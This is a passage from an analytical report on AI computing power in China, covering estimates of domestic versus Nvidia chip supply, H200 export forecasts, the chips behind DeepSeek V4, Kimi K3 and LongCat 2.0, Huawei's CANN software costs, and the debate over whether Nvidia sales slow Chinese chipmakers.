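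Chinese-designed chips supply less than half of the total computing power anywhere within these ranges. Their share would be 48 percent if ChinaTalk underestimated them and overestimated all three foreign sources, each to the limit of its range, and 13 percent if the errors ran the other way. Without rentals, the same extremes are 65 and 23 percent, so it's much less clear whether Chinese-designed chips supply most of the computing power inside China.

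The 14 percent share from DUV-made chips varies less when the foreign estimates change. It rises to 17 percent with the low estimate for rentals and falls to 11 percent with the high one. The number of dies TSMC made affects it more.

The conversion to H100e probably overstates Huawei's contribution. ChinaTalk counts a 910C as 0.77 H100e. Using 0.6 instead, in line with DeepSeek's tests, lowers the domestic share to 29 percent.

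#### Replacing the rented compute

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100e in 2026. At that rate, Huawei would need 14 months to replace rentals of 1,026,000 H100e. It would need about 8 months on ChinaTalk's low estimate for rentals and about two years on the high one. In practice it would take longer, because Huawei already sells every chip it can make, and its existing customers would have to go without. To match the rented chips, companies would also need about two million Ascend 950s, with the buildings and power to run them.

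#### What 2026 has probably changed

The April count mostly covers chips acquired by the end of 2025. Together, Chinese designers will probably add about 1.1 million H100e by the end of 2026, more than doubling the stock of Chinese-designed chips. If the only other addition were 130,000 H200s, the domestic share would reach 49 percent.

Foreign supply has almost certainly grown more than that. Adding the 620,000 H100e of smuggled chips that trade statistics suggest, and assuming that rentals doubled before the November rule, gives a domestic share of about 35 percent. The doubling is illustrative, because nobody has published a new estimate of rentals. But the calculation shows that even a very good year for Chinese chipmakers could have left their share almost unchanged.

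### Forecasts for 2026 and what happened

Soon after Trump's decision on the H200, many forecasters expected the chip to dominate Chinese purchases in 2026. One predicted that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents that year, with 60 percent from licensed H200s and 25 percent from Ascends made in China. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign factories made illegally.

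To reach the forecast 60 percent, Nvidia would have had to sell roughly 480,000 to 670,000 H200s, depending on how the B300 is converted to H100-equivalents (H100e). It had sold at most about 130,000 when it stopped shipping them in November. Chinese designers are expected to supply 1.1 million H100e, so the H200s would make up about a tenth of the combined total, and less if smuggled chips are counted. The forecast for Chinese production was also too low. Its 25 percent share comes to 200,000 to 280,000 H100e, while Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone is three to four times as high.

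Several think tanks compared possible H200 sales with what China could make itself. The table's last column makes the same comparison using Epoch AI's September estimate for Huawei.

| Forecast | H200-equivalents assumed | Domestic output assumed for 2026 (H100e) | Sales as a multiple of that output | Multiple of Epoch AI's 880,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, December 2025 | 3,000,000 | About 1,320,000 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
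| McGuire, January 2026 | 1,000,000 | About 400,000 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| CNAS, January 2026 | 890,000 | 390,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| IFP, March 2026 | 1,000,000 | About 250,000 | 4 | 1.1 |

McGuire's scenario of three million H200s predates BIS's limit on export volumes. In it, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would each receive 750,000 of the chips in 2026, enough for each to build a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest one then operating. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000.

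The January rule's 50 percent volume limit ruled out three million H200s, so McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* assumes one million. It calculates that these would increase the AI computing power installed in China that year by 250 percent compared with domestic chips alone, which implies domestic output equivalent to about 400,000 H100s.

CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) put the limit slightly lower because it assumed that only 85 percent of the two million H200s sold by then had gone to American customers. Half of those 1.7 million chips is 850,000, and AMD's chips bring the total to about 890,000. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) gave a range of 817,000 to one million. BIS later approved 879,868 chips, close to these forecasts, but China received far fewer than forecast because Beijing kept most of them out.

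#### Why the estimates of domestic output differ

IFP wrote that the largest volume allowed, a million chips, would be about four times what China could make in 2026. It would be only 1.1 times Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about memory.

CNAS estimated China's AI chip output at 390,000 H200-equivalents by averaging two forecasts. SemiAnalysis expected China to have enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, which CNAS treated as the country's entire output because it assumed Huawei would use all the available HBM. Bloomberg expected 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a stronger model, the 910D. CNAS warned that output could be much higher if China overcame the HBM shortage.

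In Epoch AI's estimate, only 121,000 of the 880,000 H100e come from chips with Chinese HBM. The rest come from the 950PR, which doesn't need HBM, and from chips with foreign HBM. An analyst who assumes that every Ascend needs HBM and that little foreign HBM is left will get a much lower total. The low forecasts were reasonable estimates of how many chips China could make with its own HBM, but they were too low for Huawei's total sales.

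Another reason McGuire's December figure is higher than Epoch AI's is that he doubled his central case for the comparison with H200 sales, so as not to exaggerate the effect of the exports. His central case was one million Ascends in 2026, half of them 910Cs and half 950s, or about 660,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects fewer chips than this high case and a larger share of the weaker 950s.

Some estimates are well below Epoch AI's. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a range of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei in 2026. At 3.5 H100e per B300, that is 217,000 to 560,000 H100e. If the lower end is right, Huawei would need almost five years of output, instead of 14 months, to replace the rented compute that ChinaTalk estimates.

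#### Demand at the end of 2026 and the gap in 2027

ChinaTalk also projected that China's stock of AI chips would need to be about 5 million H100e at the end of 2026 if demand for inference doubled during the year, 11 million if it grew fivefold and 22 million if it grew tenfold. The additions described above bring the supply to between 4 and 6 million. Chinese companies could therefore meet a doubling of demand, but to meet a fivefold increase they would have to use their chips much more intensively or run more efficient models.

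The research firm Rhodium Group estimates in *Recursive Self-Denial* that the United States would have 12 times as much computing power as Chinese firms can use in 2027, rather than 6 times, if Washington enforced its controls on rentals and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences. If the American total is the same in both cases, Chinese firms would have half as much computing power as they would otherwise. That is consistent with ChinaTalk's count, in which rented and smuggled chips make up 52 percent of China's total, although stricter enforcement couldn't remove smuggled chips that are already in China.

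Under strict enforcement, the American lead after 2027 depends mostly on how quickly Chinese chip production expands. Rhodium Group expects the lead to grow to 17 times by 2030 if production expands slowly, and to shrink to 5 times if it expands quickly.

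## Which chips train and which chips run Chinese frontier models

The 32 percent domestic share counts every AI chip Chinese companies can use, including those used to recommend videos and those standing idle, so Chinese-designed chips don't necessarily do 32 percent of the work on China's best models. The figure also gives each chip one value for all tasks, although a chip that works well for answering users' questions may be a poor choice for training the model. For frontier work, the chips companies use for the most demanding jobs matter more than the overall share.

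### What each stage requires

Developers start with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, they teach it to follow instructions, reason and use software tools. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and the developers adjust the parameters to make good answers more likely. Developers also have models write artificial examples, called synthetic data, for later training. Inference begins once the model is ready for users.

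| Stage | Processors | Memory | Network | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Heaviest demand | Must hold the model and the pending changes to it | Thousands of chips constantly exchange results | Must run for weeks without serious errors |
| Reinforcement learning: producing answers | Moderate | Bandwidth limits speed | Fast links needed only within each copy of the model | Much the same as inference |
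| Reinforcement learning: adjusting the model | Heavy, for shorter periods | As in pre-training | As in pre-training | As in pre-training |
| Synthetic data | Moderate | Bandwidth limits speed | Copies work independently | Tolerates delays and restarts |
| Inference | Heavy in prefill, light in decode | Bandwidth limits decode | Fast links needed only within each copy | Must respond quickly and reliably |

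A rule of thumb gives the arithmetic needed for pre-training:

Operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and about four to work out how to change the parameters. Most large Chinese models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, so only the parameters active for that token count. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. It would have taken over 30 times as many if all the parameters were active.

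*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates how many Huawei Ascends match one GB300, which is an Nvidia B300 paired with Nvidia's own server processor. The last column uses Cunningham's ratios to convert 16,000 Ascends, the number DeepSeek reportedly has, into GB300s.

| Measure | Ascends per GB300 | GB300s matched by 16,000 Ascends |
|---|---|---|
| Memory size and bandwidth | About 2 | 8,000 |
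| Inference | 3–5 | 3,200–5,300 |
| Large-scale training | 8–10 | 1,600–2,000 |

The inference and training ratios come from a model rather than side-by-side tests. About five Ascend 950s equal one B300 when chips are counted in H100 equivalents (H100e) by 8-bit speed. That ratio is roughly right for inference, but it makes Ascends look almost twice as useful for training as Cunningham thinks they are.

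### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 in two versions, Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. There is good evidence that V4 can run on Chinese chips. DeepSeek tested its method of spreading the model's experts across many chips on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, and found that it ran inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives. DeepSeek had never before included both kinds of chip in the same tests, according to *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), an article on the Hangzhou city government's website. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that four Chinese chip designers had adapted their products to V4 by the day of its release.

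V4's design also makes inference easier on weaker chips. In a million-token conversation, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek's previous model and 10 percent as much memory to store the conversation.

The evidence about training is much weaker. Cunningham cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek used Ascends for some of V4's training, but points out that "training" could refer to any stage from pre-training to synthetic data. Huawei didn't specify which stage.

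DeepSeek's technical report suggests that the company pre-trained the model on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek based its training software on what it had built for V3, which it trained on Nvidia H800s. It wrote replacements for one of Nvidia's mathematical libraries, and it checks new programs against hand-written CUDA versions, sometimes bit for bit. It published only the CUDA version of the program that spreads the experts across chips. None of this identifies the training cluster, but pre-training on Ascend chips would have required a second version of much of this software.

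The figure of 16,000 Ascends comes from a leaked transcript of a July 2026 talk to investors by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. He reportedly said they were equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. That many Ascends could, in principle, have pre-trained V4-Pro. If they were 910Cs running at 30 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, the job would have taken 29 days without interruptions. With the downtime from failures and restarts that Cunningham assumes for large Ascend clusters, it would have taken about 40 to 75 days.

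DeepSeek probably didn't pre-train V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips. It trains in an 8-bit floating-point format that the 910C doesn't support. The Ascend 950, which Liang mentioned to the investors, does support it, but Huawei was still making 910Bs and 910Cs in 2025, so any 950s probably arrived too late for most of the pre-training. DeepSeek more likely used Ascends in post-training or to produce synthetic data.

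The 16,000 chips would be about enough for inference. Cunningham estimates that they could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if V4-Flash handled most of the work, but only 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if V4-Pro handled all of it. He estimates demand from DeepSeek's paying customers at 3 to 10 trillion, not counting its free chatbot.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, as 吕 (2026), in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*, reports.

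The main claim about Moonshot's training comes from the US government. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes his post and notes that Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Kratsios states Moonshot's access to the chips as fact but calls their use for training only likely. If he is right, Moonshot had some smuggled chips and used others abroad, but he doesn't say how many there were or which chips did which part of the work.

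He also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, which means training K3 on Fable's answers. If he is right, some of K3's synthetic data came from chips that Anthropic uses, and no count of Chinese computing power would include those chips.

Documents that surfaced in November seem to support the accusation, but they date the rental deal to August, after K3's release, so they can't show how Moonshot trained the model. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report on the documents, which are financing papers for 32 B300 servers in Qingyang, a city in western China. Moonshot disputes the documents' accuracy and denies any business relationship with the servers' owner, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor. With eight chips each, the servers would hold 256 B300s. On Cunningham's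 figures, that cluster would need almost three years to pre-train K3, though it would be useful for experiments or inference.

K3 can run on several kinds of chip. Alibaba Cloud and Huawei supported it as soon as Moonshot released its weights, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026). Moonshot also published software that speeds up K3's prefill on Nvidia's H20 by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2. The H20's low computing speed slows prefill more than any other stage, so Moonshot probably expected people to serve K3 on H20s.

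Moonshot ran short of inference capacity. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) reports that so many people signed up after the launch that the company stopped accepting new subscribers.

### Models trained on Chinese-designed chips

The best evidence that Chinese-designed chips can handle a very large pre-training run comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company. In June 2026, it said it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 of these chips. The table compares that run with the other two runs, using the rule of thumb.

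| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Chips used for pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Not established, probably Nvidia |
| LongCat 2.0 | 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Over 50,000 Chinese-designed chips |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | Not established, Nvidia GB300s alleged |

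Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used, so Cunningham uses LongCat's figure instead. His own estimate for K3 is slightly higher, at 2.4 × 10²⁵.

LongCat therefore took about as much arithmetic as V4-Pro. Meituan didn't name the chip, but said it had less memory than an H800's 80 gigabytes. That rules out the 910C and the Ascend 950 and suggests the older 910B or something similar. Cunningham calculates that the run needed about 1.7 million chip-days, or roughly 33 days on 50,000 chips. Meituan says it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model. It hasn't published the run's duration, utilisation or failure rate, so outsiders can't tell how efficient it was.

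LongCat doesn't prove that China can train such a model with chips made entirely at home. If the chips were 910Bs, many probably contained dies from TSMC, and nearly all would have had foreign memory. LongCat also performs at about the level of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the leading models. Training compute can't explain the gap, since V4-Pro used no more. Differences in training data, post-training and research skill probably matter more, along with whatever engineering time Meituan had to devote to the chips.

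Much less is public about the chips behind Alibaba's and ByteDance's models. Tan concludes that both companies trained their most advanced models mainly in Southeast Asia, which suggests they used Nvidia chips. Alibaba has put large systems built from its own M890 chip into service in Inner Mongolia, and TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud Makes Its M890 AI Supernode Available in China* (2026) describes them as a service for business customers. This doesn't show that Alibaba trains its Qwen models on them. A research team in Shenzhen writes that the post-training software for GLM-5, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, was closely tied to the kind of chip made by Nvidia or Google.

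More Chinese companies plan to train on Chinese-designed chips. The state media report *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (Global Times, 2026) describes a project by JD Cloud and the chip designer Moore Threads for both training and inference.

### The cost of moving from CUDA to CANN

AI researchers usually write their programs in a general framework such as PyTorch, which passes each mathematical operation to a kernel, a small program written for a particular chip. Nvidia and outside developers have spent many years refining kernels for CUDA. Huawei's Ascend chips rely on its CANN software for kernels, the compiler and communication between chips. A PyTorch program may run unchanged but slowly on an Ascend, or fail because CANN lacks a kernel it needs.

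In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), researchers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute report post-training V4-Pro on Ascend 910Cs. With the publicly available software, the chips ran the model's calculations at only 11.67 percent of their peak speed, a measure known as utilisation. The team raised utilisation to 34.22 percent by tuning the software. Without that tuning, a company would need about 29,000 chips to do the work of 10,000.

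Most of the lost speed came from communication between chips and from unusual operations. Communication took up 52 percent of the running time before tuning. V4 also uses a form of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, that selects only the most relevant parts of the text. The kernels for this attention, the programs that run it on the chip, mostly found and moved data, so the chips' arithmetic units were busy less than 10 percent of the time. On ordinary matrix multiplication, the Ascends' main arithmetic units were busy over 90 percent of the time. The hardware can therefore work near its limits on familiar operations, but every new idea in model design may require new kernels.

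The 34 percent is in line with Huawei's result of about 30 percent for Pangu Ultra, a model it trained on roughly 6,000 Ascends. Neither figure is much of a guide to a run on 50,000 chips, where failures are more frequent and one slow machine can hold up thousands of others. Huawei says it has cut daily training failures by 70 percent, but does not give the number before the cut.

Inference requires less coordination between chips than training, but the software for Ascends still lags behind Nvidia's. Developers often serve models with vLLM, an open-source program. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascends, reports that the Ascend version rewrites large parts of vLLM and supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, which vary by release.

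Some of these problems arise with any new model, whatever the chip. SemiAnalysis found that one of Nvidia's inference programs didn't work well with V4 at first, and that AMD's software also had trouble in the first days.

AI may also make kernels easier to write. The Shenzhen team built an AI agent to improve its Ascend kernels. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes giving several models up to 24 hours to speed up kernels for Nvidia's H200 and for a chip from another, unnamed company. K3 did about as well as Anthropic's Fable 5 and cut the running time of one kernel from 284 to 114 milliseconds. If models can do this reliably for Ascends, the years of work behind CUDA will give Nvidia less of an advantage.

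### Do Nvidia chips train and Chinese chips serve?

Chinese AI companies are often said to train on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones for inference. This division makes sense given Cunningham's ratios, and Beijing encourages it by letting companies buy H200s for training while steering inference towards Chinese processors. Cunningham also thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

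However, this only partly describes what companies do, because Nvidia chips also do a great deal of inference in China. The H20s that Chinese companies bought are poorly suited to training, and when Moonshot looked for Nvidia chips in Europe, it wanted them mainly to serve users. Blackwells are also excellent at inference. According to NVIDIA, its GB200 systems deliver 30 times as much performance per watt as the H200 when running V4-Pro at similar speeds for each user. A company with enough Blackwells would have little reason to reserve them for training.

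Chinese-designed chips have trained LongCat and Pangu Ultra. The description is accurate for the pre-training of China's strongest models, as far as outsiders can tell.

Post-training falls between training a model and running it. Most of the time goes to producing answers for reinforcement learning, which is closer to inference than to pre-training. A company can therefore move much of this work to Ascends and still use Nvidia chips to adjust the model. Post-training can now change a model's ranking. At the end of July, DeepSeek released an updated V4-Flash with the same size and design. DeepSeek says that, with only additional post-training, the model substantially outperformed the preview of the much larger V4-Pro on several coding and agent benchmarks. If Ascends produced many of the answers used in that post-training, they contributed to frontier work, whether or not they did any pre-training.

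### Why a small number of Nvidia chips matters

Suppose a company has 1,000 GB300s and 10,000 Ascend 950s, and a GB300 does the work of nine Ascends in training and three in inference. The table shows the company's capacity, in GB300 equivalents, under two arrangements.

| Arrangement | Training capacity | Inference capacity |
|---|---|---|
| GB300s train, Ascends serve users | 1,000 | 3,300 |
| Ascends train, GB300s serve users | 1,100 | 1,000 |

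Both arrangements provide about the same training capacity, but the company can serve more than three times as many users if it trains on the GB300s. The value of the Nvidia chips therefore depends partly on having Ascends to serve users.

One training run also needs relatively few Nvidia chips. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 GB300s could, in theory, complete a run the size of K3's in about five days, or 250,000 chip-days. A 90-day run would need about 2,800 GB300s, or 7,000 H100e, which is 0.25 percent of the computing power that ChinaTalk counts as available to Chinese companies. The same run would take about 27,000 Ascend 950DTs.

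Developers test designs and data on smaller models before the final training run, which Cunningham thinks may account for a fifth or less of a project's computing. Five times the final run's computing in the same 90 days would require 14,000 GB300s, or just over 1 percent of ChinaTalk's total. The true figure would be higher because real clusters lose time to failures, but even a few percent is far below the 36 percent of the total that rentals supply.

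By this arithmetic, the 2,300 Blackwells that INF Tech uses in Indonesia could finish a K3-size training run in under four months. Tan is probably still right that they are too few for a whole project, because the experiments would take far longer than the final run. But a company that ran its experiments elsewhere could do the final run on a cluster this small.

Licensed imports look more important from this angle too. If ByteDance or Tencent connected the roughly 10,000 H200s it received in summer 2026 into a single cluster, it could complete a K3-size training run in about two months.

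### What would move to Chinese chips if access ended

If the rentals ended but nothing else changed, inference would probably move to Chinese chips before pre-training did. Companies could switch the H200s, H800s and smuggled chips they already have in China from inference to training, and serve users with Ascends and H20s instead. ChinaTalk estimates that the smuggled chips amount to 452,000 H100 equivalents, more than three times the 128,000 it thinks all Chinese AI training requires.

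Getting enough of those chips into one place would be difficult. Smuggled chips are spread among many owners, often in small clusters, and are expensive to rent. A server in the disputed Qingyang deal was priced at about $2 million, which Bloomberg estimates is 350 percent above the going rate in the United States. Companies with many foreign users would also have to serve those users from China or install other chips abroad.

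Pre-training would move to Ascends if China also stopped receiving new Nvidia chips. The Nvidia chips already in China would keep working for years, but they would fall further behind those of American developers. Cunningham estimates that a project on K3's scale, run mostly on Chinese-designed chips, would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so one such project would use 16 to 31 percent of them. Five companies each running a project of that size would need 250,000 to 500,000 chips.

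A 950DT used for training can't serve users at the same time, and the more plentiful 950PR is a poor substitute for it in decode. Even if the Nvidia chips had been used mostly for training, users would therefore notice their loss early, through higher prices, slower answers or closed subscriptions like Moonshot's.

Chips from other Chinese designers could free some Ascends for pre-training by running experiments, producing synthetic data and serving smaller models. Companies can't easily combine these chips with Ascends in a single training run because their software, number formats and links differ.

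Developers would lose time as well as capacity. A K3-size training run on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about 49 days by Cunningham's central estimate (range 33 to 146), compared with five days on the same number of GB300s. A team that waits seven weeks to learn whether a full-size run worked can correct far fewer mistakes in a year.

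## Whether Nvidia sales slow or speed Chinese chipmaking

A Chinese developer that can get Nvidia chips will usually train on them and use Huawei's Ascend chips for other work. Nvidia and some US officials argue that selling to China therefore holds Huawei back. American critics argue that the sales give China more computing power without slowing Huawei.

### The case for selling

The argument for sales, often called the dependence argument, has four steps:

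1. Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips and will buy them if both governments let them.
2. Each purchase takes a customer away from Huawei or another Chinese designer.
3. Chinese designers then have less money for research and fewer users to help them find faults.
4. Developers who build on Nvidia's CUDA software stay with it, because changing platforms is slow and expensive.

According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Trump administration hoped to deprive Chinese chipmakers of revenue and user feedback. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) puts more weight on software. ITIF, a think tank that favours sales, wanted Washington to press Beijing for market access instead of taking a share of Nvidia's revenue.

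Under an old principle of export control called foreign availability, a ban achieves little if the buyer can get an equivalent product elsewhere. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, the Biden administration gave this principle little weight and tried to make the American lead as wide as possible. The Trump administration argues that such a policy hands the Chinese market to Huawei once Huawei has an alternative. Huang thought Huawei already had one. In June 2025, he told CNBC that Huawei would cover China's needs if Nvidia could never sell there, according to Newsio's *Nvidia can sell the more advanced H200 AI chip to China* (2025).

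### The case against selling

Critics start from the memory shortage that limits Huawei's output:

1. Huawei can already sell every chip it makes.
2. An Nvidia chip sold to China therefore adds to the country's computing power and doesn't replace an Ascend.
3. When Huawei can make more chips, Beijing will ensure that Chinese companies buy them.
4. Chinese factories will keep expanding whatever Nvidia sells, because Beijing wants self-sufficiency.

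McGuire concludes that Huawei's weakness is evidence that the controls work, so there is no need to sell chips to China to fend off a rival. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) cites a forecast that SMIC would make 2.75 times as many Ascend dies in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first, and argues that H200 sales are unlikely to persuade SMIC to make fewer. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) recommends restricting Huawei's supply instead of competing for its customers, by banning exports of all DUV machines that can make advanced chips and enforcing the HBM controls more strictly.

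The main disagreement is over whether an Nvidia sale costs a Chinese designer a sale, either now or once Chinese chips are plentiful.

### Chinese sales as Nvidia's access closed

Chinese designers' sales rose as Nvidia's fell, as would be expected if Nvidia had been holding them back. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives IDC's figures for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

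The table compares those six months with IDC's figures for the whole of 2025. For the three smaller suppliers, it multiplies their market shares by a total of about 2 million chips.

| Supplier | Chips shipped in 2025 | Chips shipped in first half of 2026 | Half-year as a share of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 | 70% |
| T-Head | 265,000 | About 140,000 | 53% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | About 100,000 | 86% |
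| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | About 80,000 | 69% |

A supplier whose sales hadn't changed would be at 50 percent, so T-Head barely grew and the others grew a lot.

The timing fits the dependence argument less well. If "more than 300,000" means 300,000 to 350,000, Huawei's shipments rose by 32 to 70 percent from the first half of 2025 to the second, but by only 12 to 24 percent in the first half of 2026. Growth slowed even though Nvidia, Huawei's main competitor, sold almost no H20s or H200s in China in either of the later periods. This suggests that production was limiting Huawei's shipments.

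The effect in early 2025 is harder to judge. Nvidia could sell the H20 without a licence until April, and Huawei still had stockpiled HBM to spare, so competition from the H20 may have reduced Huawei's sales. Huawei may also have been saving HBM for 2026, knowing it couldn't legally import more.

The table covers Cambricon's accounts for the first three quarters of each year. The figures come from 李 (2026), *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%*, and 郑 (2026), *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*.

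| Quarter | Nvidia's access to China | Cambricon's revenue (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | H20 sales need no licence | 1.11 |
| April–June 2025 | Washington stops H20 sales | 1.77 |
| July–September 2025 | Washington relents, Beijing discourages purchases | 1.73 |
| January–March 2026 | No H200 deliveries | 2.88 |
| April–June 2026 | Few or no H200 deliveries | 3.11 |
| July–September 2026 | Tens of thousands of H200s arrive | 3.53 |

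Cambricon's revenue rose 59 percent in the quarter when Washington stopped H20 sales, which is consistent with the dependence argument. It fell slightly in the next quarter, when Beijing was telling companies not to buy the H20. In the summer of 2026, it grew faster than in the spring even though H200s were arriving. Hygon's revenue also rose that summer, by 16 percent from the previous quarter. But the H200 deliveries were small, so these results don't show how a million H200s would affect Chinese chip designers.

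### Cambricon's stock and orders

中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) reports that Cambricon held 11.7 billion yuan ($1.8 billion) of inventory at the end of September, up from 8.2 billion in June. Customers' advance payments fell from 188 million yuan to 141 million over the same three months. A company losing customers to Nvidia might show the same pattern, because unsold chips would pile up and new orders would fall.

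Cambricon was more likely buying parts. Its advance payments to suppliers had quadrupled since the start of the year, to 3 billion yuan, which would be odd for a company with a large stock of unsold chips. A shortage of chips had also kept its sales below expectations. The advance payments from customers are weak evidence because they equal only about 4 percent of one quarter's revenue.

Cambricon is also targeting at least 100 billion yuan in total revenue for 2026 to 2028. Its revenue was 9.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it would need to average more than 40 billion a year in 2027 and 2028. The target may be too optimistic, but the company evidently doesn't expect Nvidia to win back most of the market.

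### What changes when Chinese chips are plentiful

The critics are mostly right about the short run, while Huawei can sell every chip it makes. Even then, Nvidia's absence can raise Huawei's revenue, because buyers with no alternative will pay more for each Ascend. Chinese designers raised prices in September 2026 partly because of the cost of memory, but this would have been harder if customers could have bought as many H200s as they wanted.

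Cambricon's accounts give some support to the part of the dependence argument that says higher revenue could pay for better chips later. Its research spending rose 45 percent in the first nine months of 2026, to 1.2 billion yuan. The money came mainly from customers, since government grants added only about 123 million yuan to a profit of 3.7 billion. However, research took up only about 8 percent of the increase in revenue, while inventory grew by 6.7 billion yuan, as extra money for now goes mostly into competing for scarce parts.

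The argument is much weaker for the memory makers whose supply limits Chinese AI chip output. CXMT expected to earn over 130 billion yuan in the same nine months, according to the news outlet Yicai. Almost all of its production is ordinary memory, so it can pay for new HBM factories whether or not Nvidia sells chips in China. H200 imports might make Huawei less willing to outbid buyers of ordinary memory, but pressure from Beijing probably has more effect on whether CXMT makes HBM.

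#### Software and users

Nvidia's sales are most likely to slow Chinese chipmakers' progress on training software. Huawei needs developers to run large training jobs on its Ascend chips, find what fails and write the missing programs. Because Beijing allows Nvidia's H200s mainly for training, Huawei keeps most of its inference users but loses some of the developers who would do most to improve its training software. It badly needs them because training is the part of the market Nvidia still leads, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

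ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate in China between those who want to buy the best available chips to speed up Chinese AI and those who put self-reliance first. The second group fears that buying foreign chips will make China dependent on them, which is what American supporters of sales hope will happen.

Imports could also push Chinese designers to improve their chips. Counterpoint Research's *NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China AI Chip Self sufficiency Plan* predicts that Beijing will put more pressure on Huawei, Cambricon, Biren and Hygon to catch up with the H200. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu argues that Beijing buys foreign technology to learn from it so it can build its own.

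A Chinese company will rely on CUDA for the long term only if it expects to keep getting chips that run it. Washington has reversed its export policy several times since April 2025, and each cut-off gives Chinese companies more reason to keep a second version of their software for Ascends. Liu thinks the reversals pushed China towards self-reliance and taught Beijing that Washington will back down. Washington could perhaps have kept Chinese developers dependent on CUDA by allowing steady sales for years, but it can't do so while repeatedly cutting them off.

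Epoch AI projects that memory supply will limit Huawei's chip production until at least 2028. Until then, large H200 sales would give China much more computing power, while it is uncertain how much they would delay Chinese training software. This favours the critics of the sales, although the delay may matter more if Chinese factories expand quickly after 2028.

### When H200s for China delay B200s for others

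Sales to China can also leave fewer chips for everyone else. IFP calculates the effect from the memory each chip uses. An H200 has six stacks of HBM and a B200 has eight of the same type, so Nvidia can use the same stacks for either chip:

1. Making 100,000 H200s takes 600,000 stacks, enough for 75,000 B200s.
2. At 8 bits, an H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second and a B200 about 4,500 trillion.
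3. The lost computing power is therefore (75,000 × 4,500) ÷ (100,000 × 1,979), or 1.7 times what China gains.

Epoch AI counts the B200 as 2.5 H100e, which would make the ratio 1.9. IFP gets even higher ratios for some other American chips. An H200 made for China could displace Amazon Trainium3 chips with nearly twice its computing power, or Microsoft Maia 200 chips with 2.6 times its computing power. In every case, the customers for the displaced chips get them later, when more memory becomes available.

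#### The assumptions behind the calculation

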